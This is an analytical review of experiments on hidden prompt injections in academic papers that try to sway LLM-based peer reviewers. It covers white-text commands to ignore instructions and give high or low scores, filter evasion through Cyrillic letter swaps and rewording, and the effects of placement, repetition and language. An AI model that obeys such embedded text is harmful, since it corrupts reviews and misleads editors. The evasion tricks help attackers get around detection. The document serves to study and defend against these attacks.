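In Lin's own testing, hidden commands similarly failed to change the output when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. This agrees with the experiment, but it is anecdotal, and Lin gives neither the number of attempts nor any ratings. The example he links to is a conversation with Gemini, whose web chat has sometimes failed to pass white text to the model. If Lin uploaded a PDF, the model may never have received the command. He could have ruled this out by showing that the command did change the review in the same test with a neutral request.

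### A command that ChatGPT recognised

A test by HOP, a Dutch news agency for higher education, suggests that a command can also fail because it has become well known. HOP asked ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, to review one of the Korean preprints that contained a hidden command. Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, published the results in *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*.

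Perplexity recommended acceptance and repeated the command's praise almost word for word. ChatGPT recognised the preprint as one of those flagged for hidden commands, called this a serious breach of integrity and advised acceptance only if the authors removed the text. HOP then replaced part of the command with a milder phrase with the same meaning. ChatGPT recommended a "strong accept", did not mention hidden text and repeated the praise much as Perplexity had. Without a command, both services gave less enthusiastic reviews and pointed out weaknesses.

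If the change in wording caused the change in ChatGPT's answer, the reason is unlikely to be a conflict with the reviewer's request, because the new phrase asked for the same favourable treatment. ChatGPT may have connected the original phrase with news coverage of the scandal, from its training or a web search. If so, a command that authors copy from one another would become less effective as it became better known, while a new wording might still work.

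But the article describes only one preprint and does not say how often HOP repeated each request. ChatGPT might have flagged the reworded version on another attempt, or missed the original. It would take far more reviews to support either the headline's claim that hidden commands are effective or the idea that a few words made the difference.

Collu and colleagues measured how often a hidden instruction still works after changes to its spelling rather than its phrasing. They replaced letters in parts of the request with Cyrillic ones so that a search for suspicious words would miss it. GPT-4o still followed it in 79% of reviews, down from 93%. When they altered every word, the rate fell to 23%. A filter that looks for known phrases would therefore catch authors who copy an old command but miss some altered versions that still work.

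## Target, position, repetition and language of the instruction

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, published in September 2025, Changjia Zhu and five colleagues tried a few wordings on 1,441 papers, whereas Collu and colleagues tried many wordings on a few papers. Zhu's team also tested whether moving the instruction to different pages or repeating it made a difference.

### A generic command on 1,441 papers

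The sample had 991 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and 450 submitted to NeurIPS 2022. It included 650 rejected papers and all 91 that ICLR placed in its top 5%. The reviewer was GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Because models tend to rate papers generously, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini reference papers to anchor its scores. For each possible rating, they chose one paper from outside the sample whose human reviewers had all given it that rating. They prompted the model to be critical and to give a rating only if the paper under review was better than the reference paper for that rating. They used an altered font to hide the instructions in the papers under review.

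Even with the anchors, GPT-5-mini scored the unaltered papers higher than human reviewers did, with an average of 6.86 compared with 5.70. It rated 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers at 5 or higher.

A generic command to ignore earlier instructions, write a positive review and leave out negatives raised the average rating by 0.35 points, to 7.21. Since ratings are whole numbers, a rise of that size could mean, for example, that 17% or 18% of the papers moved from 6 to 8 and the rest stayed the same.

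Zhu and colleagues report no significance test, but this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings of the unaltered ICLR papers had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, calculated from the share of papers at each rating. Even if the model's two ratings of each paper were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be only about 0.05 points.

The rise is still smaller than the effect of changing the reviewing prompt. Without the reference papers, the share of ICLR papers rated 8 rose from 50% to 66%, raising the average by about half a point. When the prompt told the model to act as the harshest reviewer on the committee, the share fell to 7% and the average dropped by about a point. The reviewing prompt may also affect how the model responds to hidden text. GPT-5-mini responded differently in Keuper's experiment, which used another prompt.

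The command hardly changed the content of the reviews, at least by Zhu and colleagues' measure. They sorted the strengths and weaknesses into eight themes, such as novelty or clarity, and compared how often each theme came up using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence between reviews with and without the command was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses, compared with 0.031 and 0.043 between human and model reviews.

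However, this measure compares proportions, so the divergence would still be zero if the command had halved the number of weaknesses in every theme. It also doesn't detect when an objection stays in the review but is worded more gently.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, counted the weaknesses instead. A similar command led GPT-5-mini to list fewer weaknesses for 34% to 38% of the papers it had originally rated below 8. The follow-up does not report how many papers had more weaknesses listed than before, so ordinary variation between reviews could explain part of this result.

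### Orders aimed at one part of the review

Zhu and colleagues then tested two field-specific instructions. One asked for a positive review with a rating of 10, and the other asked for a review that highlighted strengths and listed only one weakness. They put three copies of the instruction being tested on the first page, and also tried both instructions on GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

| What the hidden instruction asked for | GPT-5-mini complied | GPT-4o-mini complied |
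|---|---|---|
| A rating of 10 | 30% | About 57% |
| Only one weakness | 30% | About 81% |

GPT-5-mini had never given a 10 to an unaltered paper or to one with the generic command, so the 30% is clearly an effect of the instruction. The figures for GPT-4o-mini have no baseline. Three copies of the generic command raised the average score only to 7.29, so the number of copies does not explain the difference between the two instructions.

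A narrow instruction may work better because the model can follow it and still complete the review form. The reviewing prompt required a rating and a list of weaknesses. A rating of 10 or a list with one weakness meets those requirements, but a review without negatives would leave the list of weaknesses empty. Conflict with the reviewing prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because giving an undeserved 10 also broke the rule about the reference papers.

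Another possibility is that GPT-5-mini obeyed the generic command just as often, but that obeying it changed little. Suppose the model followed either instruction in 30% of its reviews, and that it gave a 10 when it followed the narrow order but only an 8 when it followed the generic one. If the remaining reviews stayed the same, the averages would rise by

generic command: 0.30 × (8 − 6.86) = 0.34

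order for a 10: 0.30 × (10 − 6.86) = 0.94.

The first result nearly matches the 0.35 rise that Zhu and colleagues measured. A broad command could therefore seem weak only because many papers already had an 8, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

The close match could be a coincidence. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a generic command raised the ratings of only 7% to 8% of GPT-5-mini's low-rated papers to 8 or above, far fewer than this explanation would predict, although the reviewing prompt was different. The ratings of individual papers would help settle this. If both instructions changed the ratings of the same papers, the model probably followed them about equally often.

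The follow-up found an even larger contrast with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An instruction to give a 10 raised the rating of every low-rated paper, while an instruction to leave out negatives raised the ratings of only 37% of them.

One weakness of a narrow instruction is that it may leave the rest of the review intact. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested hidden text on several automated reviewing systems and used a separate model to score their reviews. For one system, the scores changed only slightly. The paper suggests two possible reasons. The system's final reviewer never received the hidden instruction, and its review form included a limitations section that the instruction did not target, which gave the scoring model more reliable material.

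### Whether the page matters

Earlier research had suggested that models use information better when it is at the beginning or end of a long text than when it is in the middle. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this also applies to hidden instructions. They placed the generic command at the top of the first page, a quarter of the way through the paper, in the middle, or at the top of the last page, and counted how many papers received an 8.

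The share was 62.7% with the instruction on the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page. The study describes this as a clear U-shape. It also suggests that instructions at the beginning have the most influence, because 903 papers received an 8 with the instruction on the first page and 879 with it on the last. The study reports no significance test for these differences either.

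The largest gap, between the first page and the middle, is 3.5 percentage points. If the two sets of reviews had covered different papers, the standard error of this gap would be 1.8 points and the p-value about .054, just above the usual threshold of .05.

But Zhu and colleagues used the same papers at every position, which makes the comparison more sensitive. A paper that receives an 8 in both versions, or in neither, does not help distinguish the positions. Let A be the number of papers that received an 8 only with the command on the first page, and B the number that received an 8 only with it in the middle. The test statistic is then approximately

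z = (A − B) / √(A + B),

and the gap is significant at the .05 level if z is greater than 1.96.

A − B is about 50 papers. The published figures do not give A + B, the number of papers that switched between an 8 and another rating, but the gap is significant if that number is below about 650, or 45% of the sample. If the model's ratings at the two positions were unrelated, about 48% of the papers would switch. Even slight consistency in how GPT-5-mini rated the same paper would bring that share below 45%, so the gap is probably significant.

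The same calculation gives much stricter limits for the smaller gaps:

| Comparison | Difference in papers rated 8 | Significant if fewer than this share of papers switched |
|---|---|---|
| First page and middle | 50 | 45% |
| Last page and middle | 26 | 12% |
| First page and last page | 24 | 10% |
| Five copies and seven copies | 27 | 13% |

The last row comes from the repetition test. Zhu and colleagues call the variation in that test minimal, but the difference of 27 papers is larger than the difference of 24 that they interpret as an advantage for the first page. It is also slightly larger than the difference between the last page and the middle, which forms the right-hand side of the U. The data therefore support only a small advantage of the first page over the middle. Even that advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because four positions allow six comparisons and this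 is the largest gap reported.

Placing the instruction on the first page instead of in the middle has a tiny practical effect. If the 50 papers would otherwise have received a 6, it raises their average rating by 0.07 points.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested three positions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 papers and three reviews of each. A stronger command raised the average score from 7.03 to 8.97 at the top of the first page, 8.90 at the bottom of a middle page and 8.94 at the bottom of the last page. The averages varied by about 0.1 points between runs, so the test could not have detected a position effect as small as the one in GPT-5-mini, but it makes a large effect unlikely for Gemini 2.5 Pro with this command. Position mattered more for Gemini 3 Flash, where *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that the last page was most effective.

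*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in the list and whether the models followed it. This is only weak evidence against the U-shape, in which models neglect the middle of a text, because a list of instructions from the user is very different from one sentence hidden in a long paper.

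Zhu and colleagues recommend that submission platforms scan papers for suspicious patterns at the beginning and end, where they found the command most effective. But a command in the middle worked almost as well in their tests, which is a reason to scan the whole paper.

### Repeating the command

An author might repeat a hidden command in case the model gives too little weight to a single copy. Zhu and colleagues tested three, five, seven and nine copies of the generic command. The average ratings were 7.29, 7.27, 7.26 and 7.25, and the number of papers rated 8 was 928, 935, 908 and 909. Adding copies beyond the third did not help. The first few repetitions may have helped slightly, since the average with three copies was 0.08 points higher than the 7.21 reported for the basic command.

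Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model either accepts an instruction or rejects it, so further copies have no effect. The flat averages fit this idea, but they would also fit a model that rates many papers slightly higher after the first copy and no higher after more copies. As with the field-specific instructions, distinguishing the two explanations would require the ratings of individual papers.

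Repeating the instruction could also help it survive if software removes part of the paper before the model reads it. This experiment did not test that, because its set-up never removed part of a paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* likewise found no steady gain on Gemini 3 Flash as the number of copies rose from one to nine.

### The same instruction in four languages

All the instructions discussed so far were in English. *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) compared English instructions with Japanese, Chinese and Arabic ones, using 484 accepted ICML papers.

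The researchers wrote a sentence in white text at the bottom of the first page, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, reject the paper and give it a low score. An author would want an instruction to accept, but an instruction to reject gives a clearer test on good papers, whose scores can fall much further than they can rise. The researchers machine-translated the sentence into the other three languages.

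The reviewer was Llama 3, an open model from Meta, running on a laptop. It received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper and answered with a score out of 10 and one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. It reviewed each version of a paper once, using the setting that makes its answers as repeatable as possible.

| Language | Average change in score | Decision changed | Decision became harsher | Accept became strong reject |
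|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% |

The formula that Theocharopoulos and colleagues use for figures like those in the last column divides by all 484 papers, though they describe such figures as shares of the papers that the model had initially accepted. If the formula is right, Llama 3 accepted just over half of the papers when they had no hidden text, and the English order changed practically all of these decisions to strong rejects. If the description is right, the order overturned only about half of the initial acceptances. The formula fits much better with the 99.2% of decisions that became harsher.

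The English, Japanese and Chinese instructions differed mainly in how far they lowered the score. One possible reason is that Llama 3 follows Chinese instructions less fully. Another is that the translation software may have chosen more or less severe phrases for "a low score". The paper does not report that speakers of the languages checked the translations.

The Arabic result is more puzzling because the average score hardly moved, yet more than a third of the decisions changed, some of them for the better. If Llama 3 had followed the Arabic instruction in even a tenth of the reviews as fully as it followed the English one, the average would have fallen by about 0.6 points. More likely, the added characters changed some close decisions in either direction without the model acting on their meaning. The experiment did not test this by putting a harmless Arabic sentence in the same place,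 and without that control, the share of changed decisions is a poor measure of whether an instruction worked.

It is also unclear whether that share counts changed decisions, as in the formula, or changed scores, as in the heading of the paper's table. The difference matters most for the Chinese instruction. About 10% of the papers received a more favorable decision after an instruction to reject them if the formula is right, but if the heading is right, their scores may have changed without affecting the decisions.

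Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Arabic instruction failed because developers train models to follow instructions mostly in English, so models follow them less reliably in some other languages. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the text was damaged before it reached the model. Arabic runs from right to left and its letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so software that writes or extracts PDF text may scramble it. The paper does not report a check of the extracted text. It would help to read that text and to give Llama 3 the same Arabic sentence directly as a user's request. If the sentence was intact and the model followed it as a request, neither scrambled text nor a poor grasp of Arabic would explain the failure.

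The 6,000-character limit is an unlikely explanation, because the English sentence was in the same place and worked almost every time. Theocharopoulos and colleagues say the limit may make their estimates conservative, since it could have cut off some hidden sentences. But it may instead have raised the estimates, because a sentence at the end of a short extract could have more influence than the same sentence in a complete paper. The estimates may also be higher because Llama 3 did not have to write a review justifying its decision.

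Evidence from another task supports the idea that language matters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that translating English instructions designed to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a passport number into German, Spanish, French or Chinese made 74% of them less successful, especially those that had worked best in English.

Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers used an automated search to select instructions that succeeded in English, so almost any change of wording could weaken them. Some instructions that rarely worked in English worked more often after translation, most of all in Chinese. A model that ignores one instruction in a language may therefore still follow another in that language, and the Arabic result for Llama 3 is based on a single sentence.

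## How the starting score and the test setup shape the result

Two experiments gave GPT-5-mini a hidden request for a favourable review. In one, the average rating rose by 0.35 points, while in the other, the model accepted every paper. Much of the difference comes from the starting ratings and how the experimenters counted them. Both factors also affected an early test from December 2024.

### A rating supplied by a second model

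Ye, Pang and colleagues wrote the long outline of strengths and minor weaknesses that Lin later found in three preprints. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), they put it in tiny white type after the conclusion of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and had GPT-4o review the papers with and without it.

Ye and colleagues used LLM-Review, a system that extracts the text of a PDF and asks a model for a review in a single request. Its reviews cover novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject and suggestions, but contain no score. The team therefore trained a second model, a small version of Llama 3, to predict a rating from the strengths and weaknesses in a review, using examples from a set of 28,028 human reviews from ICLR 2024. On the tenth of those reviews held back for testing, its predictions averaged 5.16, and the human reviewers' ratings averaged 5.15.

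By this measure, the outline raised the average rating from 5.34 to 7.99. Both scores came from the second model, not from GPT-4o. The second model had learned to predict ratings from the text of human reviews, and its accuracy on those doesn't establish that it scores GPT-4o's reviews correctly. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o listed strengths and weaknesses in a similar tone whatever the paper's quality, which made it hard to tell which decision a review favoured.

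When Collu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the papers itself, the same outline raised the average by only 0.77 points, from 7.81 to 8.58. The two experiments started almost 2.5 points apart but ended within about 0.6 points of each other. They used different papers and reviewing prompts, so the second model may not be the only reason for the difference. But a model trained on human ratings will probably give a lukewarm review about a 5, even if GPT-4o would have given the same paper an 8.

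The 2024 experiment produced a stronger result for the criticisms in the reviews, which, unlike scores, have no upper limit. Without the hidden outline, 53% of GPT-4o's criticisms matched one made by a human reviewer of the same paper. With the outline, 16% did, and the share matching the hidden text rose from 3% to 83%. GPT-4o also did the matching, using a procedure that earlier researchers had checked against human judgement. The outline therefore controlled most of what the reviews criticised, regardless of how the reviews are converted into scores.

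Ye and colleagues also simulated the effect on a whole conference and estimated that replacing 5% of the human reviews with manipulated ones could push 12% of the papers in the top 30% out of that group. Only part of this change is due to the hidden text, because replacing human reviews with ordinary GPT-4o reviews also changed the ranking, though less.

### The same outline in 2026

*Beyond Imitation*, published in October 2026, repeated the test with 50 rejected papers, most of them originally submitted to ICLR 2025. It used the three review systems that Ye and colleagues had tested, and a new one of its own:

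- LLM-Review, now running on GPT-4.1.
- AI Reviewer, which writes five reviews, merges them and revises the result. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.
- AgentReview, which simulates several reviewers and averages their scores. It ran on GPT-4o.
- MLR, the new system, which reads the paper in three passes before it writes the review. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

Because LLM-Review gives no score, GPT-4.1 also inferred one from the text of every system's reviews.

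| Review system | Ye and colleagues, 2024 | *Beyond Imitation*, inferred score | *Beyond Imitation*, system's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review | 5.33 to 7.99 | 6.88 to 9.30 | None |
| AI Reviewer | 3.40 to 6.27 | 7.16 to 7.88 | 6.68 to 8.00 |
| AgentReview | 5.82 to 7.26 | 5.51 to 7.19 | 5.68 to 6.11 |
| MLR | Not tested | 7.30 to 8.00 | 6.44 to 6.70 |

Three of the four systems scored the unaltered papers above 6, ICLR's borderline accept, although a conference had rejected every one of them. *Beyond Imitation* suggests that authors improve their papers between the conference's reviews and public posting, and that they post only the rejected papers they consider strong. Both explanations are plausible, but the models' leniency alone could also produce these scores. Keuper used papers as originally submitted, and several models still accepted more than 90% of them.

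AI Reviewer's starting score can depend heavily on the setup. It gave rejected papers about 7 in the 2026 test but averaged only 3.40 in the 2024 test, even though that test included accepted papers. The 2026 test used a different model and left out an optional instruction that biases the system towards negative assessments. If the 2024 test included that instruction, it could explain much of the gap. The outline added 2.87 points in the 2024 test, compared with 0.72 by the inferred score and 1.32 by the system's own score in 2026, when scores started higher.

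However, a high starting score doesn't always prevent a large rise. LLM-Review's starting score was about 1.5 points higher in 2026 than in 2024, but it still rose by 2.42 points, nearly as much as the 2.66-point rise in 2024.

AgentReview's reviews became clearly more favourable, but the size of the effect depends on which score is used. The inferred score rose by 1.68 points, while the system's own score for the same reviews rose by 0.43. *Beyond Imitation* attributes the smaller rise to AgentReview's tendency to score nearly everything between 4 and 6.

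MLR's own score rose least, by 0.26 points, but this average combines two opposite effects. MLR detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations. If it gave all eight papers a 2, the other 42 would need to average 7.6 to produce the reported mean of 6.70. Scores split this way would have a standard deviation of about 2.05, close to the reported 2.10. So the outline probably added more than a point when MLR did not detect it, similar to its effect on AI Reviewer's own scores.

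*Beyond Imitation* gives two reasons why MLR caught some of the hidden text: the system focuses on understanding a paper before reviewing it, and Claude received every page as both an image and text, with the outline present only in the text. Even so, MLR missed the outline in 84% of the papers. Running MLR on the extracted text alone could show how much the images contributed.

The LLM-Review figures also depend on a change to the input. That system cuts off papers after 6,500 tokens, which usually removes the conclusion and any text hidden after it, so the experimenters added the outline directly to what the model received. The rise of 2.42 points measures how the model responds when it receives the outline. An author who hid the outline after the conclusion would often have gained nothing.

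### Three versions of 1,000 submissions

Keuper drew 1,000 papers at random from the ICLR 2024 submissions, excluding those rejected without review or withdrawn before the first reviews. He converted each PDF to text and asked ten models to fill in the conference's review form. In the reviewing prompt, he told them that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers and that a paper must be outstanding to get in.

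Each model reviewed three versions of each paper. The first had nothing added. The second had a short positive string in front of the paper, with praise and a request for high scores and an emphasis on its strengths. The third had a negative string, with a statement that the paper was bad and a request for low scores and an emphasis on its weaknesses.

The table shows the acceptance rate for each version and the share of ratings that are not options on the ICLR form, most often a 4.

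| Model | Nothing added | Positive string | Negative string | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
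| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

For comparison, 43% of the human reviews of these papers gave a 6 or higher before the authors had replied. The study's abstract reports acceptance rates above 95% "in many models", but in the latest version's table only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Medium exceed 95% without hidden instructions. Four more models fall between 85% and 94%, so most of the models were far more lenient than people, despite the strict reviewing prompt.

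Other experiments also suggest that the starting score is a poor guide to a paper's quality. When Ye and colleagues gave LLM-Review only a paper's title, abstract and introduction, the average rating was 5.11, compared with 5.34 for the whole paper. Given an empty paper, the system praised its novel method and good writing. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, GPT-5-mini's ratings were closer to those of human reviewers for strong papers and most inflated for weak ones. Weak papers, whose authors have the most to gain from hidden instructions, may therefore already score well without them.

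How much a hidden string benefits an author depends on which model the reviewer uses. If a reviewer hands the work to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chance of a favourable rating rises from 43% to 94% without any hidden text, and the positive string adds only six percentage points. With GPT-5-mini, switching from a person to the model adds 11 points and the string adds 46.

Keuper concludes that authors don't need to break the rules to counter reviewers who use language models, since the models will mostly be positive anyway. That is true of a single review, but a conference has to choose between papers. If nearly all of them receive at least a 6, it will have to look at smaller differences in score, and a hidden instruction that turns an 8 into a 10 could decide whether a paper is accepted.

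### What the negative string adds

Mistral Medium accepted 99% of the papers with nothing added and 0% with the negative string, so the text in front of the paper strongly influenced its decisions. A test with only the positive string would have made the model look almost immune, because its acceptance rate could hardly rise any further. The same goes for GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ministral 8B is a less extreme case. It was steerable to some degree, since the negative string moved its score by 47 points out of a possible 89. The positive string moved it by only one point out of a possible 11, so testing with that string alone would have made the model look resistant.

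The positive string may be less powerful than the negative one, because the reviewing prompt already asked for high standards and an order to be harsh fits it better than an order to be generous. Collu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly ignored hidden requests for high scores when the reviewer had asked for a rejection. The negative string shows that text in this position can control the rating, but not how much a favourable string would help papers that the model dislikes. The best evidence on that in Keuper's experiment comes from GPT-5-mini, which rejected 46% of the papers without a string and none with the positive one.

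### The models that barely moved

A high starting score can't explain why the positive string had so little effect on DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Without the string, they accepted between 6% and 14% of the papers, which left more room for an increase than on any other model, but the string raised their acceptance rates by three points at most.

A robust model follows the reviewer's instructions and ignores the document's. These three models often failed to follow the reviewer's, and between 56% and 70% of their ratings were not among the six that the reviewing prompt permitted. They may have overlooked the hidden instructions for the same reason they overlooked that list, without recognising them as illegitimate.

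Keuper makes a similar point, and speculates that models may be vulnerable because they follow instructions precisely. All five of his models with no invalid ratings dropped to 0% acceptance under the negative string. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 70B had the same share of invalid ratings, 56%, yet the negative string lowered Flash-Lite's acceptance rate by 51 points and Llama's by one. Llama started at 14%, so it had little room to fall, but Flash-Lite's result shows that a model can fail to follow the rating scale and still follow the string.

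The acceptance rate also misses some changes in these three models' ratings, such as a string moving a rating from 3 to 4 or from 4 to 5. Qwen3's rate rose from 12% to 17% with the negative string. With 1,000 papers, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so the string probably did affect the ratings, but not in the intended direction.

Another possible cause is the length of the input. Keuper ran these models locally, and programs for running local models can cut off a long prompt, which might remove the hidden instruction, the rating scale or both. Theocharopoulos and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, and a hidden English instruction to reject the paper changed almost every decision. They used a different version of Llama and a different prompt, but their result is a reason to doubt that Llama models in general resist such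 text.

Researchers could check this by putting the request for high scores in the reviewing prompt, where it would be a legitimate instruction. If Llama 3.1 70B ignored it there too, its behaviour in Keuper's test would be evidence that it follows instructions poorly, not that it is secure. Until someone runs this check, the results for these three models are poor evidence of resistance.

### Two results for GPT-5-mini

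In Keuper's test, the positive string raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu and colleagues' study of 1,441 papers, a generic command raised the same model's average rating from 6.86 to 7.21. The two experiments differ in at least five ways.

| Difference | Keuper | Zhu and colleagues | Tested separately on GPT-5-mini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the text | Plain text before the paper | Hidden inside the paper | Only places within the paper, with little effect |
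| Wording | Praises the paper and asks for high scores | Asks for a positive review without negatives | Partly: an order for a 10 worked in 30% of reviews |
| Reviewing prompt | States how selective ICLR is | Includes a reference paper for each rating | Only without hidden text |
| Papers | Random ICLR 2024 submissions | ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, 55% accepted | No |
| Measure | Share rated 6 or higher | Average rating | Needs no experiment, only the individual ratings |

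An acceptance rate can rise sharply while the average rating rises only a little. Keuper's result implies that 46% of the papers moved from a rating of 5 or lower to 6 or higher, which brought the acceptance rate to 100%. If each of those papers rose only from 5 to 6 and the other ratings stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.46 points. The true rise may have been much larger.

One can also convert the other result into an acceptance rate, at least roughly. Let s be the share of papers rated 8. If GPT-5-mini gave nothing higher than 8 and used only the ratings on the ICLR form, then

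acceptance rate ≥ average rating − 5 − 2s.

The smallest acceptance rate occurs when every paper below 6 has a 5, since lower ratings would have to be balanced by more 6s. With the generic command on the first page, 62.7% of the papers had an 8. If the reported average of 7.21 comes from the same reviews, the acceptance rate was at least

7.21 − 5 − 2 × 0.627 = 0.956, or about 96%.

The share of 8s without the command is known only for the ICLR papers, where it was 50%. If that held for the whole sample, GPT-5-mini accepted at least

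6.86 − 5 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.86, or 86%,

of the papers with nothing hidden in them.

In both experiments, GPT-5-mini accepted nearly every paper that contained a hidden request for a favourable review. The experiments differed mainly in how many papers it accepted without the request, which was about half in Keuper's and most in the other. A study that reported only acceptance rates would therefore have found a rise of 46 points with Keuper's setup and at most 14 with the other, even if the model had obeyed the hidden text equally often in both.

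The follow-up study, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, counted papers that reached a score of 8, whereas Keuper counted those that reached a 6. The follow-up's command lifted only 7% to 8% of GPT-5-mini's low-rated papers to an 8, which seems to contradict Keuper even more strongly. But a command that turned every 5 into a 6 would register no effect by this measure, even though Keuper would count every paper as a success.

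The measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Keuper's negative string pushed every paper below 6, so any paper that would otherwise have received an 8 lost at least three points. That is a much stronger response than an average shift of 0.35 suggests, although nobody gave GPT-5-mini a negative command in the other setup.

Of the remaining differences, the placement of the text is the most likely to matter. In Keuper's experiment, the user's message consisted of the string followed by the paper. Nothing marked the opening sentences as part of the paper, so GPT-5-mini could reasonably treat them as a request from the user. Collu and colleagues needed imitation markup to make text inside a PDF look like such a request. The position tests by Zhu and colleagues don't settle this, because they only moved the command from one page of the paper to another.

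The wording probably contributes as well, since Keuper's string includes a request for high scores and the generic command doesn't. But GPT-5-mini followed an order to give a 10, which is also a request for a high score, in only 30% of reviews. This comparison is imperfect, because a model that doesn't give a 10 might still have raised a 5 to an 8.

The reference papers could weaken or strengthen the effect of a hidden command. They give the model a reason not to assign an undeserved rating, which should weaken the command. But GPT-5-mini rated unaltered papers lower with them, which would leave a command more room to raise the score. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the hidden-command test without the reference papers, so the command's effect without them is unknown.

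Two further sets of reviews would separate the effect of where the text is inserted from the effect of its wording. One would hide Keuper's positive string inside the PDFs that Zhu and colleagues used, and the other would put their generic command in front of the plain text of the same papers. If all the reviews used the same reviewing prompt and the individual ratings were published, readers could calculate the average rating, the acceptance rate or the share of ratings above any other threshold.

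## Tests on models released since late 2025

Most of the models in the experiments so far came out before late 2025. In April 2026, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania reported a large test of newer ones in *This is an Excellent Paper*. They had models grade papers that contained a hidden instruction to award full marks. The instruction barely changed most of the newer models' scores, but it clearly raised Gemini 3 Pro's under some conditions.

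### The Wharton experiment

Wanjura and colleagues used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers drawn at random from the top 10,000 on the preprint repository SSRN. The models gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total of up to 10. The team anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale, which left room for scores to rise. In several earlier experiments, models already gave unaltered papers an 8.

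The short instruction was one sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give full points. The long one was a paragraph that claimed authority over all other instructions, demanded a perfect score on every criterion and told the model not to mention the message. The team placed each instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. With the unaltered paper, this made seven versions, and each model graded every version ten times:

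144 papers × 7 versions × 10 repeats = 10,080 gradings per model.

GPT-5.2 was tested both without step-by-step reasoning and with a low level of it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all frontier models (the most capable available at the time), produced about 40,000 gradings in total. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was included for comparison.

| Model | Effect of the hidden instructions on the score | Gradings that mentioned the hidden text |
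|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Small | About 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | Small | Near zero, judging by the overall average |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Over 10 percentage points on research papers with the text at the beginning or middle, none at the end | About 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average | Never |

GPT-4o-mini's scores rose by almost two points on the 10-point scale, where one point equals ten percentage points. On this model, the long instruction was up to six times as effective as the short one and worked best when placed at the end of the paper. Because the instructions raised this model's scores, ineffective wording alone does not explain the weak results for the other models.

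The abstract of *Prompting Science Report 5* describes GPT-5.2 as slightly more susceptible with reasoning than without it. This is consistent with what Collu and colleagues suspected about o3, that reasoning led it to pay more attention to the contents of a PDF.

Wanjura and colleagues' result covers only simple, obvious instructions that were not adapted to each model. Collu and colleagues made dozens of changes before one of their texts worked on an earlier Claude model, and nobody has published a similarly persistent attempt to raise Opus 4.5's grades.

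### What the average hides

Across the frontier models, the hidden instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Wanjura and colleagues call this negligible for most grading. But the average combines four model configurations, two sets of papers, two instructions and three positions, which makes 48 combinations. Gemini 3 Pro's large rises occurred on research papers with the text at the beginning or middle, which covers only four of them. If the score rose by 10 points in those four and stayed the same in the other 44, the average would be

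(4 × 10 + 44 × 0) / 48 = 0.8 points.

A rise of a full point for every affected author would therefore barely change the average. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reacted too little to account for much of the remaining 1.8 points, so the real rises were probably well above 10 points in some of these combinations. Gemini 3 Pro was most vulnerable to the long instruction. The effect for an individual author depends on which model the reviewer uses, and with Opus 4.5 it is almost zero.

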